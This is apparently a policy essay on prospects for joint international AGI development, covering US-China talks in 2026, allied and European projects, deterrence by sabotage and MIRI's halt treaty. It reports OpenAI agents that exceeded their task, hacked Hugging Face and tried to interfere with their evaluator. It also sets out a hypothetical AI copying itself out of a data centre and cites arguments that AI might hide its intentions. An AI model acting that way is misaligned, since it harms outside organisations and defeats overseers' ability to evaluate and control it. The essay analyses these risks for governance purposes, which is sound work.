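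Both governments had ideas for filling these gaps. Bessent wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. He also mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, listed three likely topics for November: how to grade risks, which incidents each country must report and how quickly, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. The commentary also called for a way to deal with a side that failed to report. That would make reporting through the channel an obligation, as the Chernobyl conventions did for nuclear accidents.

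#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day he said that he opposed strong regulation meant to control the technology and would not allow it, which could be consistent with agreeing to guardrails if they are very weak.

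The next day Bessent described a more definite result, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military action on its own and that humans should always be involved, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell from outside whether an officer approved a strike or only watched the software launch it. Both countries also give up little by agreeing to it, since neither country's generals are eager to give up command.

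Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this competition and the understanding on military AI, and there may be none, since governments can agree not to let AI start a war while still competing to build better AI. But members of a joint AGI project would have to share their chips and models, so they couldn't compete in this way.

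The dialogue and the incident channel are forms of communication. The understanding on military decisions is a loose limit, and the guardrails might become limits if somebody defines them. The chip controls are limits that one country imposes on the other. None of these steps involves joint development or a promise to consider it.

Even the communication has been slow to develop. As of 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the next session of the dialogue as due that month. By 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the article, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would be a step from communication towards limits.

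Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariffs are the main business left over from Shenzhen. For the AI talks, an agreed list of reportable incidents would be a real advance, and about the most anyone could expect from the meeting.

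### A group without China

A project could begin among American allies, as MacAskill proposes. This would avoid the deepest rivalry, between the United States and China. The United States and its allies also already cooperate on the AI supply chain. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs. Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, all on MacAskill's list of founders, have signed it. In November 2026 the United States concluded a pact on AI supply chains with nine allies.

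Cooperation of this kind could make a joint project easier to build, because officials from the right countries get used to working together and learn where each depends on the others. But Pax Silica leaves each country's companies to develop and sell their own products. It has no common laboratory or shared ownership of models, and it doesn't stop anyone from training a frontier model outside the group. Its members also have a reason to be content with it, since a country that makes essential parts for data centres can profit from the AI race without paying a share of a trillion-dollar training run.

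The obstacle to an allied project is therefore mostly in Washington. American companies have the leading models and can raise money without foreign governments. MacAskill counts on the allies' threat to withhold equipment, but that threat is weaker while they depend on the United States for defence and for access to its AI. His argument about sharing costs becomes stronger if private investors lose patience, which could happen without any accident.

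An allied project would also leave China out, so it could slow down at dangerous moments only if its lead were large enough or China agreed to slow down too. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they give China more reason to build its own chips. Bessent reported that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy.

### A group without the United States

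Europeans have been calling for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2018, when a network of AI researchers now called CAIRNE took up the idea. Some supporters want a central laboratory and others want a network of existing ones, but few aim to build AGI.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published one of the more detailed plans in January 2025. *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with €30–35 billion for its first three years. That is a large sum for a European research project, but only a few per cent of what MacAskill estimates a single training run would cost.

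In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" and compared the partnership behind them to CERN. Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as the computing centres that the EU was then setting up. Scientists and companies would share the machines, as physicists share an accelerator at CERN, but would use them to train their own models. European companies would therefore go on competing to build AI rather than build it together.

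The Commission's shared research programme is much smaller. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million. RAISE links researchers who develop AI with those who use it in fields such as medicine and climate science. RAISE could not train a frontier model on that budget, and the Commission doesn't intend it to.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that middle powers could pool their money, computing power and researchers to develop advanced AI together. Such a project has a better chance of starting soon than one that needs American and Chinese consent, because governments that fear depending on foreign AI already have a motive to join, and the EU has institutions that can hold a joint budget.

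But the project would depend on the United States for chips, because American companies design most of those it would use and the American government decides who may import them. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in return, though such a fight would hurt both sides. Europe and its partners also could not stop American or Chinese companies from building AGI first. They would add a competitor, perhaps a more careful one, to a race that MAGIC and MacAskill's project were designed to end. A competent third laboratory might earn its members a place in later negotiations, but it might equally make those negotiations harder by adding another party with something to lose.

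### The company leaders

Any project that includes the United States would need the leading companies' staff and models. Some of these companies' leaders have supported joint development in principle, usually as something to do later.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This resembles a capability trigger, except that OpenAI decides whether another project qualifies, and no government can enforce the promise.

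In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI ability grew each year. They also thought the world would eventually need something like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful systems.

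Altman has kept the last of these ideas, saying at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the world might need an IAEA for AI. He also warned that centralising the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin. A project that many governments controlled might meet that objection, but it might not if the United States had a majority of the votes.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more consistent. In February 2025 he called for an international research collaboration on AGI modelled on CERN, a body like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, and something like a technical UN to decide how people use the systems. At Davos in January 2026 he said he had long hoped that the world's best scientists would work together on the final steps as AGI came close, but that international cooperation was difficult at present. Hassabis thus puts the joint project near the end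 of development, when the leading company would have the most to give up. He has also said he would support a pause if every other company and country accepted one, but this support is easy to give because it depends on everyone else agreeing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply chain, deny advanced chips to its adversaries and use the resulting lead to gain military superiority. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until holdouts such as China found it better to accept the terms than to keep competing. His proposal is closer to *Chips for Peace* than to a joint laboratory, because he doesn't ask the democracies to merge their companies.

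He was still arguing for chip controls in January 2026, both in *The Adolescence of Technology* and at Davos. At Davos he said that if China could not get the chips, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was confident the two of them could work something out. They might well agree to slow down, but an agreement between two companies would give other governments no share in the AGI and no vote on its use.

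## Would an AI crisis produce a joint project?

People who think governments will build AGI together only after a crisis believe leaders won't make the sacrifices a joint project requires until they have seen harm. They also believe a crisis could be enough to bring the project about. For that to happen, the crisis must be clear, traceable to AI and survivable. Washington and Beijing must also draw the same lesson from it, and enough time must remain to negotiate and build. If a crisis is necessary but every crisis fails at least one of these conditions, governments will never build AGI together.

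If each of the three conditions had an independent 60% chance of holding, all three would hold after only about one crisis in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). The 60% figure is illustrative, but someone who thinks each condition is fairly likely should still expect most crises not to meet all three.

Leaders do resist making sacrifices before a crisis. On 8 September 2026 Bessent said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Public worry hasn't overcome this resistance. In a Future of Life Institute poll in autumn 2025, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable.

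But the Trump administration has imposed some restrictions on AI without waiting for a disaster. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to an unpublished framework for frontier models, which the Center for American Progress calls a de facto licensing system. The government also used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent spoke in May of "step function" gains in AI ability and of the Treasury's work with the 11 largest American banks to fix software flaws. A jump in ability can apparently worry a government that has seen little harm, as supporters of capability triggers assume. Still, giving foreign governments a share of AGI would be a far greater sacrifice than these measures.

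The debate over warning shots is mainly about whether a crisis would be clear enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that governments would respond badly. His example was Covid-19, which killed millions of people without leading governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The United States restricted its funding of such research in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory caused the pandemic, and an AI disaster with a disputed cause could produce a similar delay.

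Helen Toner, executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has more faith in evidence. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that honestly showing China what Americans are observing is "a huge way to influence" it. She was referring to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The available forecasts offer moderate hope about human survival. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates that if power-seeking AI systems had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, there would be a 40% chance of the problem growing until humanity permanently lost control, and a 60% chance of people containing it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity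 by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median figures for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were about 2% and 0.4%. Neither source estimates what governments would agree to after a crisis.

An AI failure too large to explain away might also come too late for humanity to survive it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI able to defeat humanity would have reason to hide its intentions until it could win. If so, the failures people see before then would come from weaker systems, and companies could fix each one as an ordinary bug.

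Washington and Beijing could still draw different lessons from a clear crisis. When American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, the Trump administration rejected the idea because of the race with China, and China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering" (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology (Thorbecke 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders worry less about their own labs than about an American one rushing out a model it can't control. After an American accident, Beijing might therefore demand controls on American companies, while Washington might decide it needs better security and a longer lead.

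The US and China would probably find it easier to agree on testing and reporting than on a joint project. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that Chinese rules and laws in California and New York all require companies to report serious incidents. These requirements reflect a shared view of what is dangerous, but they don't settle who should build AGI.

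The time left after a crisis would depend on how close AI was to improving itself. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated in 2025 that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. Even the interim Intelsat agreement took two years. A joint project could save time by taking over existing data centres, but governments would first have to agree on who controlled them. According to a Lawfare article on the G7, leaders who do nothing now may have to act under intense time pressure without the infrastructure or shared trust they need. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wrote in May 2026 that waiting until after a catastrophe to govern AI would be "surrender".

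### Three hypothetical crises

Suppose an AI system copies itself out of an American company's data centre, runs on stolen computing power in several countries and damages hospitals and banks before engineers shut it down. The company and the US government would know most about what happened, and both would have reasons to play it down. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted in 2024 that even catching an AI trying to escape would persuade its developer to stop using it. Some of the developer's staff could call the attempt a fluke and point out that competitors were still going ahead.

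If the damage were too public to dismiss, this crisis would favour national control first and then perhaps a halt. Governments might cooperate to find the remaining copies, which would give Chinese and American engineers some practice working together. But an escape would mainly show that nobody could control such systems, which is a poor reason to build a stronger one, even jointly. Joint development would become attractive only if leaders blamed the accident on competition between companies and still expected somebody to build AGI.

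Criminals might use a model that anyone can download to shut down power companies in a dozen countries. Investigators could probably show that the criminals had used AI, but it would be harder to show that the attack would have failed without it. Governments would want to restrict who can obtain such models and to share warnings and fixes. The United States and China could both support this, since neither wants non-state groups to have these weapons. But China has made freely downloadable models central to its AI strategy, so it would have to give up more than the United States. A joint AGI project would do nothing about the models that criminals already had. This kind of crisis therefore favours national controls and limits on releasing models. If the attack involved something like an engineered pandemic, governments might also halt the training of the most dangerous models.

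The third possible crisis is a sudden lead rather than an accident or attack. An American company automates its own research and within a few months is years ahead of everyone else. Other countries would badly want a joint project, but the United States would have the least reason to offer one. It might still share control with allies in return for chipmaking equipment, money and political support, much as Kennedy sought partners for a satellite network after a Soviet success in space. China would have to choose among accepting American dominance, stealing the model and attacking the data centres. A sudden lead is thus the crisis most likely to produce a joint project among allies, but also the most likely to lead to conflict between the United States and China. A Chinese lead would probably frighten the allies into cooperating more quickly, but they would have less to share.

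### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 resembled mild versions of the hypothetical escape. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards.

Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. The Center for American Progress took the July incidents as evidence that AI's abilities were approaching or overtaking its developers' safeguards.

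More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of pacing development as soon as possible, and OpenAI's chief scientist supported coordinating to slow future development if necessary. But neither company committed to a formal pause. In September Amodei publicly called for pacing, citing the Hugging Face incident.

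It is harder to show that the July incidents affected the talks between governments. The Center for American Progress wrote that the shock had "no doubt" helped leaders see a reason to engage, but it quoted no official who said so. China had already announced an AI dialogue after the May summit, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. When Bessent described his proposed notification system on 20 September, he spoke of "common threats" and of greater transparency between the two leading AI powers, but he named no incident in the remarks that the Associated Press reported.

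Bessent gave similar reasons in November, saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the need to manage new risks would grow as AI advanced, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Xinhua's Russian-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control, again without mentioning an incident. The only danger of this kind that officials raised was AI-assisted hacking. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that companies police themselves and share information.

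The 2026 incidents were alarming enough for the companies involved to stop training, but the governments responded with talks about alerts and testing, and nobody in either government proposed a joint laboratory. This doesn't refute the view that a crisis would bring agreement, because people who hold it can fairly reply that the incidents did too little damage to count.

### Deterrence by sabotage

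*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects rivals to restrain each other without sharing anything. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival approach superintelligence unopposed, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. The threatened country could spy on the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, and attack its power supply and cooling with malware. If all this failed, it could bomb the data centres. They expect that no country will bid openly for dominance, since each knows the others would respond this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

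*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already roughly describes the situation, because data centres are so vulnerable to sabotage, but that governments should make the situation more stable. Governments could tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept inspections that reduce false alarms.

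Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, since better algorithms can produce a leap that spies don't notice. A government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. David Abecassis of MIRI argued the same year that deterrence needs red lines that rivals can see, set well before AI begins to improve itself. MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a government would strike first, in peacetime, at a project that has not hurt anyone, and the other side might respond with force.

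Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines. They argued that a project large enough to matter is hard to hide from intelligence agencies because it employs many people and uses enormous amounts of electricity, and that a rival unsure where the red line is may be more cautious. These answers are reasonable for a project that takes years, but weaker if the decisive stage takes weeks and happens inside data centres that are already running. By the time a government confirmed its suspicions, the leading country's AI might be good enough to defend itself.

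MAIM is an alternative to a joint project, but it could also lead to one. If any country building AGI alone would be attacked before it finished, a joint project might be the only way to build it. Both sides would have something to trade, unlike in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. But countries that regularly sabotage each other's laboratories would find it difficult to run one together, and governments might settle for a slower race.

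### MIRI's halt treaty

MIRI wants governments to agree before a crisis. Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's draft. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and accept monitoring. The ban would start at 10^23 for further training of an existing model. People could keep using existing AI.

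Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading chip of 2023, and keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a single hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to break the ban by reaching 10^24 operations. But it would reach 10^22 in about 18 days, and a cheat could link several clusters together.

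Verification would therefore start with the chips. Inspectors would track them from the factory to the data centre and check what they were computing. Governments would also use their own intelligence agencies, demand inspections of suspicious sites and protect whistleblowers. The treaty would ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the rules harder to verify, because better algorithms would let people do more with fewer operations. The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, since a few researchers could make such advances without owning many chips.

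Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but they believe the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today. They also believe that a government that understood the danger would want the treaty out of self-interest, whether or not it trusted its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares add that countries have made far greater efforts when they thought their survival was at stake, as in the Second World War. MIRI argues that governments should act early because there may be no survivable catastrophe to learn from, and because each improvement in algorithms makes verification harder.

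This answers the claim that a halt is impossible, but not the claim that leaders won't believe in the danger without a crisis. Bessent's reason for refusing to pause was that China wouldn't pause either, and a verified treaty addresses that directly. A harder obstacle is that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) mentions. One practical advantage of a halt over a joint project is that negotiators could leave open who will own AGI, where it will run and what values it will have.

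### Preparing before a crisis

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis opens a short window for new policy, and that people who have already worked out a solution are best placed to use that window. The test ban and the Chernobyl conventions fit this pattern because negotiators had earlier drafts or guidelines to work from. For AI, MIRI's treaty and MacAskill's draft are two such texts. Forethought's proposed convention would at least decide beforehand who meets and when.

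Work on verification needs to start earlier than work on a treaty's text. A lawyer can revise a treaty in a week, but engineers would need much longer to design, test and install devices that show what a chip is computing. If both governments had tested these devices together before a crisis, neither would have to take the other's word during one. The devices' records could also help investigators establish whether AI had caused the crisis.

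Governments could also agree on warning signs and on how each would respond to them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines that AI must never cross. Wagman similarly argues that the United States and China should negotiate when to slow down or pause, rather than how fast AI may advance. Her possible indicators are rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in computing power, and practices that make it harder to see what AI systems are doing. If the indicators showed that safeguards could not keep up with AI's progress towards a dangerous ability, developers would slow or pause specified work before AI reached it.

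Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and to carry serious enough consequences, that keeping the agreement is in each side's interest. Her proposal asks for much less than a permanent cap, and it doesn't depend on leaders recognising a disaster. But the thresholds would be hard to set. AI already does a growing share of AI research, and the Hugging Face incident involved an attempt to interfere with an evaluation. Setting the thresholds at today's levels would mean an immediate slowdown, which both governments have rejected. If they were set much higher, the slowdown might start too late. Each side would also have to let outsiders measure things that its companies treat as secrets.

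Preparation of this kind would probably make a crisis more likely to end in some agreement. It saves time and helps Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as dangerous before either has someone to blame. It can't make a crisis clear or survivable, and it may tempt leaders to wait because a plan already exists.

An AI crisis would help bring about warnings or limits more than a joint project. A hotline or a pause can begin with a few pages, but a joint laboratory requires many more decisions, and governments that had delayed those decisions would have to make them while frightened and in a hurry. Supporters of joint development might do better to prepare a pause that includes a promise to negotiate how work will resume. The pause would allow time for negotiation, and the countries that had stopped would have to decide together who could start again.
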